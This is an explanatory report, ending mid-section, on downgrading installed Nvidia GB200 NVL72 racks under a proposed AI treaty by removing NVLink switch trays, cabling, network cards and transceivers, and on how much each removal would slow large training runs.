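# Removing NVLink Switches, Copper Cabling and Optical Transceivers from Installed AI Server Racks

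## What links the chips in an AI rack, and why might a treaty cut those links?

Removing the interconnect from an AI server rack means taking out the switches, cables and optical modules that carry data between its chips, while leaving the chips in place. In principle the chips can still compute afterwards, but they can no longer work together quickly, which training a large AI model requires. An international agreement limiting AI development could use removal to downgrade existing machines instead of destroying them or guarding them permanently.

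The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. This suits AI models because a model is largely a huge collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding them repeatedly. Data centres mount GPUs in racks, which are steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. One widely used rack, the GB200 NVL72 from the American chip company Nvidia, holds 72 GPUs and wires them all together.

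### Two networks

GPUs in a large data centre are connected by two networks. The scale-up network joins a small group of GPUs so tightly that they work almost as one machine. In an NVL72, that group is every GPU in the rack. These GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's proprietary link, through switch chips in the rack and copper cables at its back. The scale-out network joins racks into clusters of thousands of GPUs. It uses InfiniBand or Ethernet, the two common standards for data-centre networking. Much of it runs over optical fibre, with a plug-in module called an optical transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light and back.

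The scale-up network is much faster than the network between groups of chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts NVLink at about 600 gigabytes per second in servers with Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second as a standard speed for the connection between groups of chips. The NVL72 has a newer and faster NVLink than the A100 servers.

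### What the links carry

In training, a computer produces a model by working through a vast amount of text or other data and adjusting the model's parameters a little at each step. In inference, a computer uses the finished model to answer questions. In both cases, the model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The largest models don't fit into the memory of one GPU. Scher and Thiergart point out that Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, doesn't fit at 16-bit precision even into a server with eight Nvidia H100s. So developers spread one copy of a model over a group of GPUs. They can split the arithmetic of each layer, place successive layers on different chips, or distribute the model's specialist sub-networks (expert parallelism). With any of these methods, the GPUs that hold one copy have to exchange intermediate results constantly,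 in both training and inference.

Training adds another kind of traffic. A single copy of the model would take far too long to work through the data, so developers run many copies side by side, each on its own share (data parallelism). In each step, every copy computes a gradient, which contains one number per parameter giving the direction and size of that parameter's next adjustment. In the standard method, the copies average their gradients before starting the next step, because otherwise they would become different models. For Llama, this meant averaging 405 billion numbers from each copy roughly every six seconds. Copies doing inference don't need to exchange anything with each other. Each one receives tokens from its own users and returns tokens to them, which is a tiny amount of data by comparison.

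Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two small servers with two A100s each. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the servers, while inference sent about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 100,000 times less. The setup was much smaller than a real cluster and had no NVLink, but their rough calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, gave a gap of similar size.

The effect of removing a part depends on which traffic it carries. Cutting the connections between copies of a model hurts training but barely affects inference, while cutting the connections within a copy hurts both. Roughly, the optical transceivers carry traffic between copies and the NVLink parts carry traffic within one, although a single copy of a very large model can span several racks.

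### Destroy, guard or downgrade

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of AI far smarter than people, has drafted a treaty to restrict AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using existing AI. The biggest training clusters would lose their main purpose, and the parties would have to decide what to do with any chips not needed for permitted work.

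Destruction is the easiest option to verify. Inspectors watch each side destroy an agreed share of its chips, and nobody has to work out what software those chips are running. The weakness is that a country could hide chips from the inspectors. If it may keep 10% of its chips and has hidden another 5%, it ends up with 50% more than the deal intended. But hidden chips would also escape guarding and downgrading, so this is not a reason to prefer either.

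The better objection is that destroying chips is wasteful. Unlike a surplus nuclear warhead, which does nothing for the economy, even an old GPU can do useful civilian work, and shredding it is irreversible. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, or about $30,000 a chip, according to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

The draft treaty itself relies on guarding the chips. Its Article V would gather every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were doing only permitted work, such as running old models, or that they remained switched off. The treaty reserves destruction for a country that keeps breaking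 the rules. According to the notes on If Anyone Builds It, gathering the chips is currently the only feasible alternative to destroying them all, because today's chips lack the security features needed for remote monitoring. By the notes' estimate, developing those features would take two to five more years.

Like MIRI, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios, wants the chips located. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan's chip rules are meant to let both countries know where all the chips are, so that neither can defect even if it wants to.

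If the racks are only guarded, a government that expels the inspectors has a working training cluster the same afternoon. Until then, the inspectors have to establish what the running machines are doing, which is hard. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that uses network taps, devices that capture traffic for later checking, but still requires guards, access controls and inspection of the wiring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, fall back on cutting the power wherever monitoring leaves doubt. That is safe enough while the power stays off, but the chips can't do any useful work during that time.

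Downgrading is a middle option between the two. The chips survive and keep some of their uses, but an owner who wants to cheat has to repair the cluster before training on it. How useful this is depends on how long the repair takes. It also depends on something like Article V, because removing a tray requires people in the building, and confirming that it is still missing requires people or cameras there.

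### From new chips to installed ones

The idea of governing AI through its interconnect goes back to January 2024, when Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, proposed the "fixed set" in the working paper *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The paper focuses more on export controls than on treaties. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, concerns export-control objectives, and its subtitle refers to exempting chips that American rules would otherwise restrict.

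*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes in more detail how a fixed set would work. The chips form a pod, with fast links to each other and deliberately slow links to everything else. Each chip is authorised to connect only to others in its pod. A root of trust, a protected component that all the other security checks depend on, secures the arrangement. The chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an extra chip. The paper also describes a looser variant in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and a regulator can raise or lower the number of others that chip may connect to.

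Both versions have problems. Chips in large clusters fail often enough that operators must keep replacing them, which makes it hard to keep the set of chips fixed. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a few compromised devices could also carry averaged gradients from one pod to the next, so a cheater might not have to break into every chip.

The bigger problem for a treaty is that a fixed set has to be designed into the hardware, and the chips it would have to deal with first are already in racks. Scher and Thiergart adapted Kulp's idea to these installed chips by changing the networking equipment around them rather than the chips themselves. In their version, a pod of perhaps 128 chips keeps its fast internal links, but its connection to the outside drops from about 400 gigabits per second to 1 megabit per second, slower than almost any home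 broadband. This kind of cap on traffic between pods is called an interconnect limit.

Inspectors would need physical access for random inspections and for security cameras trained on the equipment. They would never need to see the model, the code or the data, which a government would surely guard more closely than its cabling. At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama into a pod would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart want a physical switch that opens the fast connection perhaps once every 48 hours. They also suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield against radio waves, because a hidden transmitter no faster than a 5G phone might be enough for a covert training run.

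They rate all this as highly feasible within two years, though they add that merely plugging and unplugging cables "would work but may not be a desirable long-term solution". They don't explain why there, but elsewhere they worry about how easily a country could reverse any limit that rests on networking equipment alone, and they cite America's exit from the Iran nuclear deal as the kind of political change that could prompt a reversal. They also see advantages in easy reversal. Governments may be more willing to sign if they can withdraw later, and owners can get their clusters back if large training runs ever become safe.

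*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that external limits, such as slow cables or physical separation between pods, are quick to introduce and need no new chips. But it cites work at Google DeepMind in which developers trained models with about a hundredth of the usual interconnect bandwidth, and concludes that interconnect limits make sense only alongside measures that track or cap total computing. This is a serious objection to mild limits, but a weaker one to the limit Scher and Thiergart suggest, because their figure already assumes that a cheater could cut the traffic 10,000-fold. They agree that later advances might force the limit to change.

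### A setting, a throttle or a missing part

An interconnect limit can be a software setting, and a prototype built by Sarbakysh and Moskvin comes close to this. The inspecting side supplies a monitoring program, and the owner installs it on every server. The program raises an alert when traffic between servers passes an agreed threshold. This costs little and leaves every machine intact, but software alone looks like a weak safeguard between rival governments. In its simplest form, inspectors must trust the owner that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered its figures. Special security hardware could make those claims more trustworthy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise finds it unclear whether existing cluster-management software could enforce limits without being easy to tamper with.

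A throttling device is sturdier. Examples are Scher and Thiergart's physical switch and a 2026 prototype by Amodo, mentioned by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, which slows the traffic of individual trays using data processing units (network cards with their own processors). The throttle could even sit inside the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for chips that run at full speed until there is a reason to slow them, and objects that permanent limits don't help anyone who wants to run frontier AI. That objection hardly applies to surplus chips, since nobody is supposed to need their full speed under the agreement. However, somebody must design and build the throttle and persuade both sides that it contains no back door.

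Removing parts avoids that problem. An inspector can see an empty slot without reading any code or trusting any electronics, and the method needs no new inventions. But it is crude, because a part is either there or not. Removal has no equivalent of the switch that opens every 48 hours, and the owner needs some slower connection left in place for loading models. The removed parts also still exist unless someone destroys them, and the owner may be able to buy new ones.

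How much that matters depends partly on the standard of security. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaty hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. Removing switch trays meets that standard fairly well, because it is hard to carry a new one past a camera unnoticed. Removing transceivers meets it less well, because a replacement fits in a pocket.

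Little has been published on removing these parts. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and found restrictions on bandwidth or latency (the delay on a link) in five of them, but their table has no category for removing interconnect parts. Scher and Thiergart mention unplugging cables, but they mean the connections between pods, which in an NVL72 cluster would mostly be the scale-out network. They come closest to discussing a split of the scale-up network when they suggest that a data centre with pods of just four chips could show that it wasn't running very large models. An NVL72 compute tray, the sliding unit that holds the GPUs, also contains four, but whether those four would still have a fast link to one another after such a split depends on how Nvidia wired the rack. Nobody appears to have worked through that question, or the rest of the rack,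 part by part. The evidence has to come from the documents that engineers use to install and repair these machines, which weren't written with treaties in mind.

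## Which parts can be removed from a GB200 NVL72, and does it still run afterwards?

Technicians can remove almost everything that carries data between the GPUs of a GB200 NVL72: the switch trays, the copper cables behind them, the network cards and the optical transceivers. They cannot remove the fast link between each GPU and a neighbouring CPU, because it is part of the circuit board. The GPUs very probably still run afterwards. Nvidia's documentation confirms that they run when a switch tray has failed, but removing every switch tray goes further, and somebody should test that before a treaty depends on it.

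With the software Nvidia documents for this rack, removing only a few of the switch trays shuts NVLink off for all 72 GPUs rather than just slowing it down.

### How the rack fits together

*Hardware*, Nvidia's documentation for its own version of the rack, lists 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. Each compute tray holds four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run the operating system. Each switch tray holds two NVSwitch chips. Power shelves and two small Ethernet switches for management fill most of the remaining space. Every compute and switch tray is one rack unit (about 4.4 centimetres) high and slides in from the front. *Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a talk at the Hot Chips conference on processor design, shows the nine switch trays stacked between a block of ten compute trays and a block of eight.

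The copper spine runs down the back of the rack. Beside it are the busbar, a metal bar that carries direct current at about 50 volts, and the manifolds, which are pipes for liquid coolant. The trays connect to all three through blind-mate connectors, which engage when someone pushes a tray in, so nobody has to reach behind the rack.

Lenovo sells the GB300 NVL72, a newer version with faster GPUs. Norton treats the two versions as the same rack design. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray rear view* shows a coolant inlet, a coolant outlet, a busbar connector and the connectors for the cable cartridges that make up the spine. Pulling out a switch tray therefore disconnects it from power, coolant and every GPU at once. The spine stays in the rack, as do the busbar and manifolds, which the compute trays need to keep running.

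A compute tray has more connections than a switch tray. As well as the NVLink connectors at the back, Nvidia's own version has these network parts:

- four ConnectX-7 network cards, one per GPU, each with a single port running at 400 gigabits per second, for the scale-out network
- two BlueField-3 data processing units, each with two ports, for storage and general management traffic
- three management ports running at 1 gigabit per second, one on the tray's own controller and two on the BlueField cards

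The tray also has about 15 terabytes of solid-state data storage, enough to hold a large model. Liquid cools the GPUs and CPUs, while fans cool the network cards and drives.

### The bandwidth arithmetic

Each GPU has 18 NVLink links. According to Nvidia's *Network Fabrics*, each link goes to a different one of the rack's 18 switch chips. A link carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction, which Nvidia usually counts as 100 in total. By that count, each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, and the rack has about 130 terabytes per second.

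The figures also agree when calculated from the switches. Each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU, so a tray with two chips has 144. At 400 gigabits per second per port in each direction, the total is 57.6 terabits per second, the figure Nvidia publishes for a switch tray.

The 72 GPUs have 18 links each, for a total of 1,296. Each link uses four pairs of copper wires, two in each direction, and each pair carries 200 gigabits per second. The spine therefore contains 5,184 pairs, which run straight from tray to tray. It is passive and does no switching.

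Every GPU has one link to each switch chip, and each switch tray holds two chips, so removing a tray takes two links, or 200 gigabytes per second, from every GPU in the rack. With one of the nine trays removed, each GPU has links for 1.6 terabytes per second. With seven removed, it has links for 400 gigabytes per second. In theory, negotiators could set the speed by choosing how many trays to leave in.

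Even with only two switch trays left, each GPU would still have four times the bandwidth that its network card provides. The card provides 100 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

An agreement that sets a bandwidth limit would need to say whether it counts traffic in one direction or both, or the limit could be off by a factor of two. An Nvidia developer article on the rack compares 1.8 terabytes per second inside it with "typically 50 GB/s" for traffic that leaves it. The real ratio is 18, not the 36 these figures suggest, because the first figure counts both directions and the second counts only one.

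### Do the four GPUs in a tray have a link of their own?

Removing the switches would split the rack into 18 of Scher and Thiergart's four-chip pods if the GPUs in each compute tray had direct NVLink connections to each other.

The GPUs don't appear to have any direct NVLink connections to each other. Each GPU has 18 links and the rack has 18 switch chips, so the switches use up every link. Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components* describes the same arrangement for the GB300, with each link running through the copper backplane to a switch chip. Even two GPUs a few centimetres apart on the same board have to send NVLink traffic out of the back of the tray, through a switch tray and back again. The lack of direct connections is inferred from the link count, but there is little doubt about it.

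The GPUs in a tray can still reach each other through NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip), a link that doesn't use the switches or the spine. Nvidia builds the GPUs into "superchips", each with one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs on a board, and NVLink-C2C connects the CPU to each GPU. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis gives the link's speed as up to 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, which is half of what a GPU gets from all 18 of its ordinary NVLink connections.

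Two GPUs attached to the same CPU can share data over these links. Nvidia (2025) warns of this as a security risk in its guide to dividing the rack into partitions (groups of GPUs that software isolates from one another). A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets a GPU use part of the CPU's memory as its own, and both GPUs can reach that memory even if an administrator has put them in different partitions. Nvidia therefore recommends keeping both GPUs in the same partition when the feature is on.

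This is a leak for a cloud company with two customers on one board. For an arms inspector, it means that a pair of GPUs can still exchange data quickly after every switch has been removed, because one GPU can write to the shared memory and the other can read from it. The exchange is probably slower than 450 gigabytes per second, since both GPUs are using the same CPU memory. An operator can turn the feature off in each tray's start-up settings, but can also turn it back on.

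The two superchips in a tray are also connected. Norton's diagram of the tray shows six links, apparently between the two CPUs, with a combined speed of about 150 gigabytes per second. So data can travel between any two GPUs in a tray, though more slowly when they belong to different superchips.

Removing parts can't change much of this, because the links are on the boards that hold the GPUs. A fully stripped rack is closer to 18 separate four-GPU servers with mediocre internal links than to 72 isolated chips. That is fairly close to Scher and Thiergart's pods of four, but the GPUs connect through the CPUs rather than NVLink.

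### The network that remains

Removing the switch trays does not affect the scale-out network. Each GPU can still use its 400-gigabit network card to reach the other GPUs in the rack and every other rack in the cluster, at an eighteenth of the NVLink speed. Programs may not need much rewriting to use this route. The *MNNVL User Guide* (2025), Nvidia's setup manual for these racks, says the company's communication libraries work over InfiniBand, Ethernet and PCIe (the standard connection for cards inside a computer) as well as NVLink.

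Removing the optical transceivers cuts this network too. The ConnectX-7 cards in one rack have 72 sockets for plug-in modules, and a technician can pull the modules out without opening the tray. But other hardware can be plugged into the empty sockets. For the GB300, Lenovo Press lists direct-attach copper cables, which have plugs at both ends and need no separate transceiver, among the cables its tray supports. Copper reaches only a few metres at these speeds, but that is enough to connect neighbouring racks to a switch. Removing the cards is therefore a more reliable way to keep GPUs from being reconnected than removing the transceivers.

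The storage network is easier to overlook. An agreement might require removing only the ConnectX cards, which serve the compute network, and leave the BlueField cards so that the owner can load models and serve users. That would leave more than a third of a GB200 tray's outside bandwidth in place if its BlueField cards perform like the BlueField-3 B3240 in the GB300. Nvidia puts the B3240's total throughput at about 480 gigabits per second, so two such cards could carry 960, compared with 1,600 for the tray's four ConnectX cards. It would make more sense to replace the BlueField cards with slow ones or throttle them.

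The management ports are slow by comparison, but each is still a thousand times faster than Scher and Thiergart's 1-megabit limit for a whole pod. They connect to small controllers that turn the tray on and off and report faults, so they may be a poor way to move data to the GPUs, but inspectors would still have to account for them. A fully stripped rack would have 18 left, one on each compute tray, because the other 36 would be removed with the BlueField cards.

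The table sets out what each removal leaves behind. "On paper" means that the wiring remains, whether or not Nvidia's software will use it.

| Parts removed | NVLink left per GPU | Other connections left |
|---|---|---|
| One switch tray | 1.6 TB/s on paper | Links through the CPUs, compute network, storage network, management ports |
| Seven switch trays | 400 GB/s on paper | The same |
| All nine switch trays, or the copper spine | None | The same |
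| Transceivers of the compute network | 1.8 TB/s | Links through the CPUs, storage network, management ports; empty sockets that accept copper cables |
| ConnectX cards | 1.8 TB/s | Links through the CPUs, storage network, management ports |
| All switch trays, ConnectX cards and BlueField cards | None | Links through the CPUs within each tray, one management port per tray |

### Taking the parts out

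Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* gives the procedure for a GB300. The technician powers off the tray, disconnects any external cables, opens a handle on each side and slides the tray out until it stops. The technician then takes off the inner rail and attaches an air compressor to one of the coolant couplings at the back. The equipment list includes a lifting machine, containers for fresh and waste coolant, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder, caps for the couplings, covers for the NVLink connectors and a spill kit. Some of this equipment is for refilling a tray, which a permanent removal wouldn't require.

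Removing the switch trays is routine for a data centre that already runs these racks, but it requires training. Lenovo's *NVLink switch tray replacement (trained technician only)* restricts the work to technicians certified by the company's service division, so inspectors would probably watch the owner's technicians do it. Lenovo also warns that the rack could tip over if several trays are open at once, so the technicians would remove the nine trays one at a time.

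The software also needs preparation. In its partition guide, Nvidia tells administrators to delete every partition before they work on a switch tray or the cable cartridges, and to recreate the partitions after installing the replacement.

The cartridges look harder to remove than the switch trays. They are at the back, next to the busbar and the coolant pipes, and each one presumably plugs into many trays. A technician would probably have to shut down the whole rack and slide those trays forward before the cartridge came free. Removing the spine has the same effect on NVLink as removing all nine switch trays, but the rack would look untouched to an inspector standing in front of it. Removing the switch trays leaves a visible gap about 40 centimetres high in the middle.

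One of the cartridges also holds a small memory chip that stores the rack's serial number, and the management software reads it from there. Taking out the whole spine would remove this electronic identity, which an inspector might want to keep.

Cooling the stripped rack should be manageable, although this is a judgement from the design, not a documented result. Quick-connect couplings of this general type normally contain valves that close when the two halves separate, so an empty slot shouldn't leak. Removing the switch trays also reduces the heat load. Airflow is more likely to be a problem, since air can escape through a large gap and bypass the parts that fans are supposed to cool. Data centres usually fit blank panels over empty slots to prevent this, but a panel would hide the gap from a camera, so inspectors might ask for a transparent or perforated one.

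### Running with some trays missing

A GB200 NVL72 tolerates missing compute trays well. According to the partition guide, a partition stays healthy when a technician removes a tray, and the remaining GPUs can keep working. Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, a page for cluster administrators, includes sample output from a site with seven racks. The output shows 123 compute trays, three fewer than the 126 in seven full racks, and lists all seven NVLink networks as healthy.

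This suggests a different way to shrink the scale-up network. If the parties left only four compute trays in a rack, its 16 GPUs would keep their full NVLink speed, but each could reach only 15 others over NVLink. Nvidia's software already supports this configuration. However, the other 14 trays would have to be moved elsewhere, and giving them NVLink again would require more racks with nine switch trays each.

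Missing switch trays have a different effect. According to Nvidia's partition guide, if one switch tray or even one switch chip fails in a single-rack system, all GPUs in all partitions lose NVLink. The guide exempts partitions that don't use the failed switch, but every GPU in this rack has a link to every switch chip, so the exemption doesn't apply.

In its setup manual, Nvidia also tells operators that all 18 links on each GPU must be up, and that the driver can't interact with other GPUs if any link is inactive. An offline switch tray is one of the causes it lists for an inactive link. Nvidia's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation v85.1.1100* (2025), which covers the monitoring software, lists the loss of a switch among the faults that can make a partition "unhealthy", a state Nvidia doesn't consider operational. Nvidia's *Known Issues* reports that one type of NVLink traffic fails after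 a restart of only some of the switch trays, and the remedy is to restart the control software once all the trays are back online.

So removing switch trays one at a time doesn't lower NVLink speed in nine steps, at least with this software. Removing seven trays should leave each GPU with no usable NVLink, not with 400 gigabytes per second. An agreement that required a reduced NVLink speed would need either Nvidia to write software for it or another way to limit the speed.

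The sample output for a normal NVL72 shows it in "adaptive bandwidth" mode, which doesn't cover the links lost when a switch tray is removed, although the name suggests that it would let the GPUs continue at a lower speed. Nvidia's *Networking NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation* defines the mode in terms of trunk links, which run between switches and matter in a related product that joins two racks of 36 GPUs. The links lost with a switch tray in an NVL72 run from GPUs to switches.

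The same documentation lists a "degraded" state for a GPU with one or more links down, separate from the state for a GPU that can't take part in NVLink at all, so the software may be able to work with fewer links. But according to the partition guide, when a link between a GPU and a switch fails, the software marks the GPU as having no NVLink. The controller's error list also includes an error for a partition with missing switches, which suggests that the software checks for them.

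### Why one missing tray isn't enough

If one missing tray shuts down NVLink for all 72 GPUs in a rack, inspectors could save labour by removing one tray per rack instead of nine. In a data centre with 1,000 racks, they would handle 1,000 trays instead of 9,000.

The problem is that only software prevents the owner from using the remaining eight switch trays. Their switches and wiring are still in place and could carry 1.6 terabytes per second per GPU. Somebody who could change the control software might recover most of that bandwidth without buying or smuggling any hardware. It is unclear how hard this would be. It might require Nvidia's help, changes to protected firmware, or new ways of routing traffic that the chips don't support well. But a government with many idle GPUs would have a strong reason to try, and Nvidia itself might add support for running with a missing tray, since ordinary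 customers dislike losing a whole rack when one tray breaks.

Nvidia seems to be moving toward racks that can run with switch trays missing. Its material on sixth-generation NVLink, used in the later Vera Rubin racks, advertises "the ability to run with a partially populated rack" as new. Since the GB200 already copes with missing compute trays, the new ability presumably concerns switch trays. That is consistent with the GB200 lacking it, but it also shows that the limitation can be designed out. Nvidia's *Overview* of a software release for the GB300 mentions a feature called NVLink Recovery that is on by default, but the name alone doesn't show whether it can handle a missing tray.

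An agreement should therefore be based on the NVLink hardware remaining in the rack, not the NVLink speed that today's software allows. That requires removing either all nine switch trays or the whole spine.

### Starting up with no switches at all

The best evidence that a fully stripped rack would run comes from switch failures. After a switch fails, the partition can no longer run NVLink jobs, but administrators "can use standalone GPUs in the partition to run workloads", according to Nvidia's partition guide. If a GPU can work without NVLink when one switch tray fails, removing the other eight trays should make little difference to it.

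A similar state can occur in ordinary operation, because an administrator can configure the rack to start with no partition. No GPU can then communicate with another over NVLink until someone creates a partition. A table in the partition guide recommends no repair for GPUs that are outside any partition and whose NVLinks are all down. If those GPUs should be in a partition, it recommends resetting them. Nvidia evidently considers a GPU with no working NVLink acceptable in some circumstances.

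This setting is also the closest option in these manuals to turning NVLink off. It would be a poor substitute for removing parts, because an administrator can set up a new partition in a few seconds.

Removing all nine switch trays differs from having a failed tray because it also removes the software that manages NVLink. That software runs on one leader tray, typically the first in the rack, according to Nvidia's instructions for creating partitions. If some step in a GPU's start-up waits for a reply from it, the GPU could stall, or CUDA, the Nvidia software that nearly all AI programs use to run on its GPUs, could fail to start. A GPU that was already running when a switch failed doesn't show whether a GPU can start without the management software, because it had completed its start-up while that software was available.

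In its manual, Nvidia recommends that after a full shutdown, operators turn on the switch trays first, check that they are healthy and only then power on the compute trays. This raises a mild concern that the compute trays need the switch trays to run, but it doesn't show that they do, because the order makes sense for any rack that is going to use NVLink. More encouragingly, according to the same manual, a program that stays within one tray doesn't need the service that lets GPUs in different trays share memory over NVLink.

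The stripped rack probably starts, perhaps after configuration changes. It would fail Nvidia's standard tests after a restart, which check for 18 active links on every GPU. Monitoring systems at many sites would raise alarms or take the trays out of service until someone changed the rules.

A cheap experiment could settle this question. An operator could shut down one rack, remove its nine switch trays, turn the compute trays back on and run a small model on each GPU, then on each pair of GPUs and on each tray. The operator could also measure how fast GPUs exchange data through the CPUs, which matters more for the agreement than whether the rack starts. The test should include a complete power cycle without the switch trays and be repeated after each major software update, because an update could stop the driver from starting without the switches.

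## How much would each removal slow a large training run?

Removing only the switch trays from GB200 racks would probably make training a large model take three to six times as long. Removing only the links between racks would limit the size of a run more, but a single rack could still exceed the 10^24-operation limit in MIRI's draft treaty after about five months. With both removed, a single compute tray would need more than seven years to reach that limit. These are rough estimates, and the last one assumes that the trays can't work together over whatever slow links remain. Recent training methods have made that assumption less safe.

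### What each kind of parallelism sends

Developers divide training between GPUs in four main ways and usually combine several of them. Llama 3.1 405B is an example of how much data each method moves. According to Scher and Thiergart, Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 H100s for most of the training, and each copy processed about 131,000 tokens per 6.2-second step.

In data parallelism, each copy of the model sends and receives about 810 gigabytes of gradients per step, at two bytes per number. This traffic is split across 128 GPUs, so each one sends only about a gigabyte per second on average, while each compute network card in a GB200 rack can send 50. Data parallelism therefore works well on the scale-out network.

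Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different GPUs. Each GPU sends its intermediate results for every token to the next one, and corrections later come back the other way. In Llama, the results for one token are 16,384 numbers, so a GPU sends about 4 gigabytes forward per step and gets about the same amount back. This is the lightest load of the four, and it can also travel between racks.

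Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer across a group of GPUs, which must combine their partial results before they can continue. Each exchange moves about as much data as a pipeline handover, but there are several exchanges in every layer, and Llama has more than a hundred layers. The total comes to terabytes per step, and the GPUs often sit idle during the exchanges. Developers therefore try to keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

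Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many specialist sub-networks and each token uses only a few of them. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, routes each token to eight of 256 specialists, plus one that handles every token. Sending a token to its specialists and collecting the results takes about 190 kilobytes per layer, compared with about two bytes to identify the token itself. The larger figure is based on data sizes in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's paper on its hardware. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026), a study of training on NVL72 racks, cites earlier findings that the expert layers take up more than half the time in large training runs.

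Removing the switch trays mainly slows tensor and expert parallelism, while removing the transceivers mainly slows data and pipeline parallelism. The size of the slowdown depends on how much traffic a developer can move to the remaining network.

### What happened when the US limited interconnect

The United States has already tried a mild version of this idea in its export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a licence requirement for selling advanced AI chips to China. It applied only to chips that could both exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions, and perform the equivalent of at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

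A seller could avoid the rule by lowering either number, and Nvidia lowered the interconnect bandwidth. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower NVLink. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the H800's NVLink ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. The 400 is the total for both directions, and DeepSeek's engineers found they could use about 160 in each.

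DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 GPUs, eight to a server. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company's engineers worked around the H800's slower links. They avoided tensor parallelism, divided the model into 16 pipeline stages, and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. As a result, much of the traffic to and from the experts had to cross InfiniBand at 50 gigabytes per second.

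This communication would otherwise have taken about as long as the computing. The engineers overlapped it with the computing using a schedule called DualPipe, in which a GPU computes on one batch of tokens while the data for another is in transit. They also designed the model so that no token used specialists in more than four servers. A token crossed InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carried it to the right GPUs inside that server. Handling this traffic occupied 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU.

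According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek successfully trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek puts the computing at 250 billion operations per token, so the whole run took about 3.7 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a run.

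The slower NVLink seems to have slowed DeepSeek's training very little. DeepSeek's figures imply that each H800 performed about 370 trillion useful operations per second. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which covers Nvidia's training software, reports 368 trillion for the same model on H100s with full-speed NVLink. The two sources may count operations somewhat differently, but the figures show no sign of a large slowdown.

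The US government had already given up on the interconnect threshold by then. It dropped the threshold in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published V3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The full rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is more specific. Officials had learned that some chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new thresholds use computing performance, both in total and relative to the size of the chip. (In a reply to one commenter, the same document states that the bureau is keeping the transfer rate, but the new thresholds don't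 contain one.)

DeepSeek's training run is good evidence that halving the speed of NVLink doesn't prevent large training runs. It is weaker evidence about removing NVLink completely, because DeepSeek relied on it to forward tokens inside each server. It provides almost no evidence about cutting the scale-out network, because DeepSeek had the full network, with eight 400-gigabit cards for every eight GPUs.

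### Removing only the switch trays

A GB200 rack without its switch trays still has one 400-gigabit compute network card per GPU, the same as DeepSeek's cluster. Its owner could train a model much as DeepSeek did, but with two disadvantages.

The GB200 computes faster than the H800, so it would spend more time waiting for the same network. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports 1,048 trillion operations per second for each GB200 GPU when training DeepSeek-V3, nearly three times the H100's rate. DeepSeek's network was only just fast enough for H800s. If the network limits training speed, each GB200 GPU slows to roughly the speed of an H800, about a third of its normal speed.

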